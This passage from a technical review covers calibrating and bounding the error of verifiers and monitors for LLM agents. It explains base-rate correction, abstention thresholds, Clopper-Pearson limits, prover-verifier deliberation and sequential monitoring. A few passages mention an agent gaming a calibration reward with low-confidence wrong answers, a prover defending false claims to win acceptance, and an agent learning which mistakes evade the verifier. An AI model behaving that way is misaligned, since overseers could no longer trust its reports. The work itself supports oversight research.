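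Even after Platt scaling, Kaddour and colleagues' GPT reviewer would be little help in choosing between patches. Its AUROC was only 0.58, so the rescaled estimates were probably all fairly close to 35%, the share of correct patches.

### When the base rate changes

Suppose a verifier scores 500 correct and 500 wrong attempts, and gives a certain score to 150 of the correct ones and 100 of the wrong ones. An attempt with that score has a 60% chance of being correct. The verifier then moves to harder work, where only 200 of 1,000 attempts are correct. If it still gives that score to 30% of correct attempts and 20% of wrong ones, 60 correct and 160 wrong attempts receive it. An attempt with the same score now has about a 27% chance of being correct (60 out of 220).

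If the base rate changes from *b* to *b*′, a calibrated probability *p* becomes *p*′:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{b'/(1-b')}{b/(1-b)}$$

In the example, the odds fall by a factor of four, from 1.5 to 0.375. A user who knows the new base rate can correct every score this way, which amounts to changing only *c* in Platt scaling. Estimating one base rate takes fewer labelled cases than fitting a new curve.

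The correction is no longer accurate if the new work contains different kinds of error, such as more outdated addresses, which a reviewer can't spot without the customer list.

### Giving the verifier more evidence

Zhang, Seedat and colleagues (2026), in *Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification*, built a verifier called GLEAN for agents that diagnose patients from hospital records. The agent reads the patient's history, orders examinations and names a disease. GLEAN retrieves a clinical guideline for that disease, and an LLM judge rates whether each of the agent's steps follows it. If *s*<sub>t</sub> is the judge's probability of "yes" at step *t* of *T*, the accumulated evidence is

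$$S=\sum_{t=1}^{T}0.5^{\,T-t}\,\ln\frac{s_t}{1-s_t}$$

so each step counts half as much as the next. Logistic regression, which has the same form as Platt scaling, converts *S* into a probability after fitting on 100 labelled trajectories.

Zhang and colleagues added the parts one at a time, with Qwen2.5-7B as both agent and judge:

| Version of the verifier | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Judge sees only the agent's output | 0.65 | 0.37 |
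| Adds the trajectory | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| Adds the guideline | 0.79 | 0.26 |
| Adds up the evidence from each step | 0.85 | 0.22 |
| Calibrates the result | 0.86 | 0.04 |

The guideline and the step-by-step evidence account for most of the gain in discrimination. Calibration left the AUROC almost unchanged and removed most of the remaining calibration error. With an empty placeholder instead of the guideline, the calibrated verifier had an AUROC of only 0.63 but still a fairly low ECE of 0.09.

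The tests covered only the diagnosis of three abdominal diseases. Calibration was also less reliable for each disease than for all three together. The ECE was 0.04 overall but between 0.05 and 0.09 for individual diseases, although smaller samples also tend to raise it.

Zhang and colleagues tested each verifier on another agent's work. The verifier built for Qwen3-30B had an ECE of 0.055 on that model's diagnoses and 0.117 on those of Qwen2.5-7B. The verifier built for Qwen2.5-7B was calibrated no worse on Qwen3-30B's diagnoses than on its own agent's. Half of each agent's trajectories in the test were correct, so a change in the base rate can't explain the first verifier's larger error on Qwen2.5-7B. In a hospital where the agent was right 90% of the time, the base rate would matter too, and a diagnosis scored at 60% would have about a 93% chance of being correct.

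### Training an agent to state its confidence

More evidence can also make an agent more confident in wrong answers. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured a 3-billion-parameter model's average confidence on questions it got wrong. They tested it without tools, with tools it was prompted to use, and with tools it had been trained to use. On NQ, a set of factual questions, that confidence rose from 88% without web search to 95% after training with search. On mathematics problems from the 2024 AIME, it fell from 97% without code execution to 87% after training with it. Three other data sets showed the same pattern.

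Xuan and colleagues suggest that a search nearly always returns something, which an agent can mistake for support, while faulty code often produces an error message. That is plausible, but they tested the tools on different kinds of question, which may explain part of the difference. Search also raised accuracy on NQ from 15.5% to 43.1%, so the overall gap between confidence and accuracy probably shrank. But the model became more confident in its wrong answers, and 87% confidence in those is still far too high.

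They then trained search agents with a reward for both accuracy and calibration. If *q* is the agent's stated confidence, the reward is

$$R=\begin{cases}1+\beta_1\left(1-(1-q)^2\right) & \text{if the answer is correct}\\ -\beta_2\,q^2 & \text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}$$

where β<sub>1</sub> and β<sub>2</sub> are positive weights. A correct answer always earns at least 1, and a wrong one never earns more than 0.

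A simpler reward gives 1 for a correct answer and subtracts the squared error of the confidence. Under that rule, correct and wrong answers both earn 0 when the confidence is 0%, so an agent can score fairly well by giving wrong answers with low confidence. The 3-billion-parameter model trained this way had an ECE of 0.09 and an AUROC of 0.94 on NQ, but its accuracy was only 22.3%, about half that of the model given ordinary search training. A user who compared the two models only on ECE and AUROC would have chosen the less accurate one.

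With the separated reward, accuracy was 45.5%, the ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.30 and the AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.70. The AUROC rose on all three sets of questions for each of the three models that Xuan and colleagues trained. Temperature scaling left the AUROC at 0.60 and cut the ECE only to 0.50. However, they set *T* to 1.5 instead of fitting it, so a better rescaling might have cut the ECE much further.

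One of those sets, SimpleQA-verified, was not used in training, and the 3-billion-parameter model's ECE on it fell from 0.61 to 0.19. Xuan and colleagues also report better calibration when they replaced the fixed copy of Wikipedia with live web search. They trained a separate agent for mathematics, so its results don't show that calibration learned from search carries over to mathematics. That agent's ECE stayed above 0.5 on the AIME problems.

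Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter agent to predict whether its whole attempt would succeed. The agent did household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation, and stated its confidence *c* at every step. After six attempts at each task, training rewarded each statement with

$$1-(c-Y)^2$$

where *Y* is 1 if that attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. On average, this reward is highest when *c* equals the true chance of success.

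Across four versions of the reward, the ECE fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Hathidara attributes much of that drop to the agent learning the base rate. Its average confidence fell from 47.5% to between 8% and 16%, and only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts. An agent that stated 5.7% at every step would have had an ECE near zero.

The AUROC over the first three steps of each attempt rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Hathidara focused on early steps because failed attempts run longer, so the step number predicts failure quite well later on. Over all steps, the step number alone had an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.74 for the untrained agent's confidence.

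After training, the agent recognized earlier which tasks it was likely to fail. But Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same task and found no clear improvement in the agent's ability to tell them apart. Training also didn't help much in choosing whole tasks. Among the half of the tasks with the highest early confidence, the success rate was about 36% before training and 35% to 36% after it.

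Hathidara also trained an agent in TextWorld, a collection of text games. The agent did get better there at comparing early steps of attempts at the same task, but a control run didn't establish that the confidence reward caused the improvement. Hathidara trained separately in each environment, so the results don't show whether confidence learned in one would be accurate in the other.

### Showing the agent its scores

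An agent can use these scores during the task, before anyone accepts or rejects the result. *CALVERT* (Vinod, Ding and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) presents CalVerT, a system designed for agents that answer questions by searching documents. At each turn, the prompt includes the agent's calibrated confidence in its answer to the current subquestion, along with a separate model's score for how well the retrieved passages support that answer. The agent then decides, without fixed cut-offs for either score, whether to search again, revise the answer, split the question or commit to the answer.

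Vinod and colleagues tested this prompt with two models on four sets of questions. They measured F1, which is based on the words an answer shares with the reference answer. F1 rose in six of the eight combinations of model and question set, but only two gains and one loss were statistically distinguishable from zero. The agents often took fewer steps, but producing the scores required much more computation. In the four combinations where Vinod and colleagues measured it, total computation was 2.6 to 3.5 times as high as without the scores.

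On one set of questions that require several searches, showing the agent only the confidence score lowered F1 from 66.0 to 39.2, while showing both kinds of score raised it to 69.7. With confidence alone, the agent kept revising answers and splitting questions until it ran out of turns. This was probably because the system calculated confidence before the search and didn't update it afterwards. A low score may have been accurate at first, but it didn't show the agent when it had found the answer.

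Vinod and colleagues also trained agents to use the scores. On 200 new questions from HotpotQA, which they had also used for training, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with the scores had an F1 of 45.6, compared with 39.7 for one trained without them. They tested the trained agents only on HotpotQA. The prompt without the training worked on some other question sets, but they didn't try it on other kinds of task.

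### From predicting failure to preventing it

Vasudev and colleagues built a verifier that predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.94. When its estimated chance of failure exceeded 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning to the agent's context. The system could intervene up to three times per run.

On HotpotQA, these interventions lowered MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64% to between 35% and 39%. Qwen-3-8B lost 2 to 7 points, and GLM-4.7 lost 0 to 4. Calibrating the verifier first made no consistent difference. Nearly all the harm came from interventions in the first two steps of runs that were about to succeed. After such an intervention, the agent often abandoned a correct answer and began an unnecessary search, which triggered more interventions.

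Whether interventions help overall depends on three rates: the share *p* of runs that fail without them, the share *r* of those failures that they rescue, and the share *d* of successful runs that they ruin. The change in the success rate is

$$\Delta = p\,r-(1-p)\,d$$

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *d*/(*r* + *d*). In a trial on 50 ALFWorld tasks, Qwen-3-8B failed 89% of the time, interventions rescued about 12% of the failures and they ruined about 56% of the successes. The failure rate therefore had to exceed about 82%, and it did. Out of 100 such tasks, interventions would rescue about 11 and ruin about six. If the same two rates applied where only 40 of 100 runs fail, they would rescue about five and ruin 34.

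The full ALFWorld test also showed a gain for Qwen-3-8B, of up to 2.8 points. This supports running a small trial first, but it is only one case. The rule can't be wrong about the runs that supplied the three rates, because there it only restates whether the success rate went up. The individual rates are also rough, because the trial had only about five successes that an intervention could turn into failures, and some runs would have switched between success and failure on a second try even without an intervention.

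The AUROC of 0.94 may also overstate how well the verifier recognized runs that were going wrong. Vasudev and colleagues calculated it on samples pooled from many tasks, and Hathidara found that a score can do well in such comparisons by tracking a task's difficulty or a run's length. But better predictions would not have helped much. Vasudev and colleagues estimated that undoing actions only in HotpotQA runs that would otherwise fail would yield a gain of 4 to 8 points.

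For a single run, the cost of the intervention matters too. If *p* is now the chance that this run will fail, *V* the value of a success and *C* the cost of intervening, an intervention is worthwhile when

$$p\,r\,V>(1-p)\,d\,V+C$$

Suppose an attempt at the duplicate remover has a 60% chance of failing and a success is worth 10. If undoing a step repairs 12% of failures (*r* = 0.12) and spoils 56% of successes (*d* = 0.56), it would gain 0.72 on average and lose 2.24, so it is a bad idea even if it costs nothing. A person who could repair half of the failures without spoiling any correct work would gain 3, which justifies a cost of 1. At a 10% chance of failure, the same person would gain only 0.5, which is less than the cost.

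Calibration also doesn't identify the cause of a likely failure, which matters when deciding whether to retry. An agent that tends to make slips and one that can't open the customer list can have the same calibrated probability of failure, but a retry may help only the first.

When interventions ruin more successful attempts than they rescue failing ones, Vasudev and colleagues recommend letting the agent finish several attempts and then choosing the best. On HotpotQA, always picking the better of two attempts would have raised success rates by 7 to 11 points. This requires a verifier that can compare attempts at the same task, an ability that Hathidara's training did not clearly improve in ALFWorld. GLEAN did better in diagnosis, where using three guidelines to pick one of 16 attempts by Qwen3-30B raised accuracy from 59% to 78%. Picking the diagnosis that most attempts reached gave 70%.

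## When should a verifier withhold its verdict, and what do statistical guarantees cover?

A verifier can abstain when its confidence is low and pass the case to a person. This makes its remaining verdicts more reliable if its confidence tends to be lower on the cases it would get wrong. With enough labelled cases, a user can calculate an upper limit on how often those remaining verdicts are wrong. But this limit applies to the average error rate over cases like the labelled ones, and the risk in a particular case may be much higher.

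### The trade-off between coverage and risk

Coverage is the share of cases on which a verifier gives a verdict, and selective risk is the error rate among those verdicts. Suppose a reviewer judges 100 attempts at the duplicate remover and states its confidence in each verdict. It is wrong on 2 of the 40 verdicts with at least 90% confidence, 4 of the 30 between 80% and 90%, 6 of the 20 between 70% and 80%, and 4 of the 10 below 70%. The user can set a minimum confidence and send everything below it to a person:

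| Minimum confidence | Verdicts given | Wrong verdicts | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 16 | 100% | 16% |
| 70% | 90 | 12 | 90% | 13% |
| 80% | 70 | 6 | 70% | 9% |
| 90% | 40 | 2 | 40% | 5% |

Raising the threshold lowers both coverage and risk, because the less confident verdicts are wrong more often. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, a higher threshold would reduce coverage and leave the risk at around 16%. Rescaling the scores wouldn't improve the trade-off, since it keeps the verdicts in the same order.

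The best threshold depends on what errors and reviews cost. If a wrong verdict costs $10 and a person can settle a case correctly for $1, the verifier should withhold any verdict with more than a 10% chance of being wrong. Verdicts between 80% and 90% confidence are wrong 13% of the time, so a person should settle those cases, even though the selective risk at a threshold of 80% is 9%. The total cost is $160 without abstention, $90 with a threshold of 80% and $80 with a threshold of 90%.

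### How many cases it takes to support a low error rate

The 40 most confident verdicts include two errors, a rate of 5%, but 40 cases are too few to establish that the true rate is that low. The Clopper-Pearson bound converts the count into an upper limit. For *w* errors in *m* verdicts, the limit is the error rate *R* at which *w* or fewer errors would occur with only a small probability δ:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{w}\binom{m}{i}R^i(1-R)^{m-i}=\delta$$

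With δ = 5%, a user who sees two errors in 40 verdicts can be 95% confident that the true error rate is at most about 15%.

If there are no errors, the equation reduces to (1 − *R*)<sup>*m*</sup> = δ. A verifier with a true error rate of 5% would get 58 verdicts in a row right 5.1% of the time, and 59 in a row 4.8% of the time. A user therefore needs 59 verdicts without an error to claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%. The user needs 93 verdicts if one is wrong and 124 if two are. Only verdicts above the threshold count, so at 40% coverage the user needs about 148 labelled attempts to get 59 of them.

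A good verifier can easily fail this test. One with a true error rate of 2% has only a 30% chance of getting 59 verdicts in a row right. The 95% confidence level describes the method, not any one result. If many users calibrated their verifiers this way, up to one in 20 would end up with a limit below the true error rate.

### Why searching for a threshold needs a correction

Suppose the user tries 20 thresholds on the same labelled cases, discards those whose limit is above 5%, and keeps the one with the highest coverage. Each threshold has up to a 5% chance of looking safer than it is. Because the user picks only from those that look safe, the chance of ending up with a misleading limit can be well above 5%.

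The Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of thresholds tried. With 20 thresholds, δ falls from 5% to 0.25%, and the user needs 117 error-free verdicts instead of 59. The limit then holds whichever threshold the user picks. The correction is stricter than necessary when neighbouring thresholds select nearly the same cases, as they usually do. The user can instead choose a threshold on one set of cases and calculate the limit on a fresh set. This needs no correction but takes more labels.

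### A judge that searches before it abstains

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, used such limits with LLM judges that decide whether a short factual answer is correct without seeing a reference answer. Their system gives an uncertain judge a second chance before it abstains:

1. The judge rules from its own knowledge. The system calculates its uncertainty from the probabilities that the model assigns to "True" and "False", and issues the verdict if the uncertainty is below a first threshold.
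2. Otherwise, the system searches the web for the question, adds the top three results to the prompt and asks the judge again. It issues the new verdict if the uncertainty is below a second threshold.
3. If the judge is still too uncertain, the system abstains and flags the case for a person.

To set the two thresholds, Badshah and colleagues ran both stages on 1,000 labelled answers. They tried every pair of thresholds and, among the pairs whose Clopper-Pearson limit met their target, kept the one with the highest coverage. They then measured risk and coverage on another 1,000 answers, and repeated the whole procedure with 100 random splits of the data. The table gives averages for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge that rated answers from the same model. The last column gives coverage after a Bonferroni correction for the search.

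| Question set | Target risk | Measured risk | Coverage | Coverage with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 10% | 8% | 63% | 1% |
| TriviaQA | 20% | 16% | 100% | 93% |
| PopQA | 10% | 9% | 87% | 0% |
| PopQA | 20% | 12% | 100% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 10% | 5% | 4% | 0% |
| HotpotQA | 20% | 18% | 74% | 30% |
| NQ-Open | 10% | 5% | 2% | 0% |
| NQ-Open | 20% | 18% | 82% | 5% |

The average risk stayed at or below the target for all four judges, both answering models and all four question sets. But strict targets left little coverage. At a target of 5%, this judge ruled on 12% of the TriviaQA answers and almost none of the answers in the other three sets.

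The proof behind the guarantee applies to a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, whereas the main results use the best of up to a million pairs. Correcting for that search reduced coverage on NQ-Open from 82% to 5%. Badshah and colleagues consider the correction far too strict and expect a sharper one to reduce coverage much less. The measured risks only partly support this view, because they are averages over the 100 splits, while the guarantee concerns how often the risk on a single split exceeds the target.

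On HotpotQA, with a target of 20%, the second stage raised the judge's coverage from 5% of answers to 74%. Badshah and colleagues attribute such gains to the evidence from the web. But the second-stage prompt reached 57% without the search results, so much of the gain on HotpotQA may have come from the new prompt. The evidence mattered more on TriviaQA, where it raised coverage from 38% to 63% at a target of 10%.

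### Questioning the agent about its answer

A verifier can test an answer by questioning the agent instead of relying on a score. *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) calls this prover-verifier deliberation. One model, the prover, answers a multiple-choice question and breaks its argument into three to five separate claims. A second model, the verifier, accepts the argument, rejects it or challenges its weakest claim. After a challenge, the prover can defend its answer or change it. The system treats an answer as reliable only if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it.

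Sedoc and colleagues tested this on the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond. They also tried a simpler method, in which one model answers eight times and the system reports an answer only if all eight answers match.

| Method | Model calls per question | Coverage | Selective risk | Error rate on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned by Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 3 | 77% | 15.8% | 47.8% |
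| The same, with Haiku told to challenge by default | about 6 | 65% | 10.1% | 39.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 answering eight times | 8 | 72% | 8.5% | 37.5% |
| GPT-5.4 questioned by GPT-5.4-mini | about 3 | 43% | 2.4% | 37.2% |

In every row, the reported answers were much more accurate than the rest. But asking Sonnet eight times gave lower risk and higher coverage than the stricter dialogue, with only about two more calls. The two methods partly catch different errors. Sonnet's answer was correct on 96.3% of the 107 questions where both methods classified it as reliable.

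The 2.4% risk for GPT-5.4 comes from two errors in 85 answers. Even if those questions were a random sample of a user's future questions, the Clopper-Pearson upper limit would be about 7%, so the result doesn't support a claim that the risk is below 5%. The 2.4% is also the lowest risk among several model pairings, and choosing a pairing for that reason raises the same problem as searching for a threshold.

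Answers that pass the dialogue can even be less accurate than the rest. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, 15.2% of the Sonnet answers that passed Haiku's questioning were correct, compared with 22.3% of the others. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged claims it vaguely recognized and accepted those it could not evaluate. They describe the vanishing gap between the two groups as a warning sign that users can detect without knowing the correct answers. But calculating either percentage requires knowing which answers are correct, so users still need a labelled sample.

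### A limit that holds for every wrong claim

Sedoc and colleagues assume that the prover honestly defends its best answer. An agent trained to get its work accepted might instead defend whatever it has delivered. A low average error rate offers little protection against this, because the verifier could be right about most claims and still accept a particular false claim every time.

In a later analysis, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, ask for a stronger limit. For each false claim, the chance of acceptance must stay below δ no matter what the prover says. Their method requires checks that a false claim has a known chance of failing. If *q* is the highest chance that a false claim passes a properly made check, and *c* is the lowest chance that the person makes the check properly, then a false claim passes with a probability of at most

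$$\bar q = 1-c\,(1-q)$$

This formula assumes the worst case, in which every botched check lets the false claim through. The evidence starts at 1, and each passed check multiplies it by 1/*q̄*. The person rejects the claim at the first failed check and accepts it once the evidence reaches 1/δ.

Their main example is a conference schedule that an LLM claims has no conflicts. The organizer lists every requirement before the conversation starts, then repeatedly draws one at random and checks it against the records. If there are 20 requirements and one of them fails, each draw has a 5% chance of finding the conflict, and nothing the LLM says can change that chance. By the same arithmetic as before, the organizer needs 59 passed checks to bring the chance of accepting a bad schedule below 5%.

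Checking all 20 requirements once would be much quicker. In general, finding a single hidden flaw with 95% probability takes about three times as many random draws as there are requirements. Random checks work well only if a false claim would fail many of them.

Matrix multiplication is such a case. To test whether *C* is the product of *A* and *B*, a person can pick a random vector *x* of zeros and ones and compare *A*(*Bx*) with *Cx*. If *C* is wrong, the results differ at least half the time, so a wrong *C* has at most a 3.1% chance of passing five checks. Zhang and colleagues allow for human slips and calculate a limit of 3.3% for five checks and 6.2% for one direct multiplication with the same total effort. They assumed the rate of slips instead of measuring it, and a lower rate for direct multiplication would make both methods acceptable.

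More checks also give a true claim more chances to fail. If the organizer gets each of the 59 checks right 99% of the time, the chance of getting them all right is only 55%.

An LLM judge could make the checks only if its chance of passing each false claim had a known upper limit, whatever argument it is given. Benchmark results can't establish such a limit. In two stress tests, Zhang and colleagues told a prover to defend wrong answers, and an LLM verifier rejected most of them. That is encouraging, but a more persuasive prover might get more wrong answers accepted.

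### Checking repeatedly during a task

A monitor can also check an agent's work during a task, so that the agent doesn't spend hours on a run that is going to fail. Suppose it checks a run after each of 20 steps, and each check has a 5% chance of raising an alarm on a run that would have succeeded. If the checks are independent, the monitor raises at least one alarm on 64% of the good runs, since 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup> = 0.64. In practice, the monitor's scores at neighbouring steps tend to be similar, which lowers this figure, but usually not to 5%. Dividing the 5% by the number of checks would keep the overall rate at or below 5%, but the number of steps in a run often isn't known in advance.

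E-valuator, the method that Sadhuka and colleagues propose, combines all the scores so far into one number, the likelihood ratio:

$$M_t=\frac{p(S_1,\dots,S_t\mid\text{failure})}{p(S_1,\dots,S_t\mid\text{success})}$$

*S*<sub>1</sub> to *S*<sub>t</sub> are the verifier's scores up to step *t*, and *M*<sub>t</sub> is high when those scores are more typical of runs that fail than of runs that succeed. Suppose a verifier rates each step as good or doubtful, independently of its other ratings. It rates 40% of steps as doubtful in runs that fail and 10% in runs that succeed. *M* starts at 1. Each doubtful step multiplies it by 4 (0.40/0.10), and each good step multiplies it by 2/3 (0.60/0.90). Two doubtful steps at the start of a run bring *M* to 16, and a third brings it to 64.

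In a run that will succeed, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2/3 = 1, so *M* behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and plays a fair game. Such a gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. If the chance were higher, stopping at $20 would leave the gambler with more than $1 on average, which is impossible in a fair game. Ville's inequality states this for any error level α:

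$$P\left(M_t\ge \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\ \text{at some step}\mid \text{success}\right)\le\alpha$$

A monitor that raises an alarm when *M* reaches 20 therefore limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% over the whole run, however many steps it takes.

The true likelihoods are unknown, so E-valuator estimates their ratio. For each step, it fits a logistic regression to labelled runs to estimate the chance of success from all the scores so far, then converts this estimate into a likelihood ratio using Bayes' rule and the overall success rate. However, Ville's inequality holds only for the exact ratio. When Sadhuka and colleagues used the estimated ratios with a threshold based on a variant of the inequality, the false alarm rate exceeded the target on four of six datasets.

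E-valuator therefore gets its threshold from a second set of labelled runs. It records the highest value that *M* reached in each successful run and sets the threshold near the top of those values. Using the highest value from the whole run accounts for every time *M* is checked. The calculation is similar to the Clopper-Pearson bound and again requires 59 successful runs to limit false alarms to 5% with 95% confidence. With fewer runs, E-valuator never raises an alarm.

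This version kept the false alarm rate below the target on all six mathematics and question-answering datasets. On HotpotQA, with a target of 40%, it caught 78% of the failing runs and raised false alarms on 31% of the successful ones. Applying the same thresholding method directly to the verifier's scores caught only 36% of the failures. If 30% of runs would succeed without a monitor, about 57% of the runs that finish without an E-valuator alarm would be successful.

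Stopping bad runs early produced modest savings. On a set of mathematics problems, E-valuator used 84% of the original tokens (the units of text that a model processes) and kept 86% of the correct answers. Skipping a random 16% of the problems would have saved about as many tokens and kept 84% of the correct answers. The best result Sadhuka and colleagues mention is up to 90% of the correct answers with 80% of the tokens. The verifiers were fairly weak, with AUROCs between 0.59 and 0.70, and a better verifier should allow larger savings.

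Calibrated scores alone don't limit false alarms, as an example from Sadhuka and colleagues shows. In the example, 99% of runs have a 0.5% chance of success, 1% have a 50% chance, and the verifier reports both figures correctly. Among 20,000 runs, the first group would produce 99 successes on average and the second would produce 100. Stopping every run with less than a 1% chance of success would therefore stop about half of the runs that would have succeeded.

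E-valuator limits false alarms but not missed failures, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would meet any false-alarm target. A user who worries more about missed failures can swap the roles of successful and failed runs, but would then need enough labelled failures.

### What the guarantees assume

**New cases must resemble the labelled ones.** Badshah and colleagues warn that a new task, answering model or judge requires recalibration. They tested one kind of change by repeating their web searches about three months later. On average, fewer than half of the top results overlapped, but the average risk stayed below the target with the old thresholds. The questions, answers and judge were unchanged, so this doesn't show that the thresholds would still work after an update to the agent. Even without an update, an agent that learns which mistakes get past the verifier could make more of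 them.

**The labels must be right.** The Clopper-Pearson bound limits how often the verifier disagrees with the labels. If the limit is 5% and up to 3% of the labels are wrong, the true error rate could reach 8%. Badshah and colleagues mostly used labels from a 7-billion-parameter model that compared each answer with a reference. When they required an exact match instead, a 14-billion-parameter judge's coverage on NQ-Open fell from 56% to 0% at a target of 15%. Exact matching probably rejected many correct answers that used different words, so the model's labels may well be better. Even so, the verdicts a verifier can give under the same guarantee can depend heavily on how the answers are labelled.

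**Selective risk counts wrong acceptances and wrong rejections together.** Suppose a verifier gives 100 verdicts. It rejects 90 attempts, all of them wrong, and accepts ten, of which five are wrong. The selective risk is 5%, but half of the accepted work is wrong. A user who relies on accepted work should calculate the limit from acceptances alone, and needs 59 acceptances without an error to support a claim that fewer than 5% are wrong.

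**The limit is an average over all cases.** Suppose 90% of cases involve ordinary bugs, on which a verifier is wrong 1% of the time, and the other 10% involve outdated addresses, on which it is wrong 40% of the time. Its overall error rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 40% = 4.9%, which meets a target of 5%. A user whose attempt has an outdated address still has a 40% chance of getting a wrong verdict. If outdated addresses later make up 30% of cases, the overall error rate rises to 12.7%, although the verifier is no worse at either kind of case.

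Sedoc and colleagues' results contain a real example. When Gemini 3.1 Pro answered the GPQA Diamond questions and a smaller Gemini model questioned it, 97.3% of the reported answers were correct. All three errors were among the 13 reported answers in biology, while all 99 in chemistry and physics were correct. Thirteen answers are too few to establish an error rate for biology, but someone who saw only the overall figure would have no reason to suspect a problem there.

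### Separate limits, audits and bounds from the task itself

One response is to calculate a separate limit for each group of cases. In the example with two kinds of bug, the verifier could rule on the ordinary bugs and withhold every verdict about addresses, which would give 90% coverage and a 1% risk. This takes more labels, because each group needs its own 59 verdicts without an error. To claim with 95% confidence that the limits for ten groups all hold, a user would need 104 error-free verdicts in each group, or 1,040 in total.

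The verifier must also recognize which group a case belongs to. It can usually identify a programming language or a type of task, but a reviewer without the customer list can't tell which attempts keep an outdated address. A separate limit for all tasks that merge customer records would at least show that they are risky, and the user could then give the reviewer the list or send those tasks to a person.

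Zhang and colleagues derive limits that hold for each false claim, rather than only on average, and need no labelled cases. But someone has to show, for every type of task, how often a false claim would fail a check. That is possible for schedules and matrix products, but there is no obvious way to do it for a judgment such as whether a conflict of interest is material.

A user can also keep auditing a verifier after deploying it by having a person recheck a random sample of its verdicts, including the most confident ones. If the error rate rose from 4.9% to 12.7%, a sample of 200 verdicts would contain about 25 errors instead of 10. But a user who recalculates the limit every week is again taking repeated looks, and needs either a stricter limit for each look or a running test like the one based on Ville's inequality.
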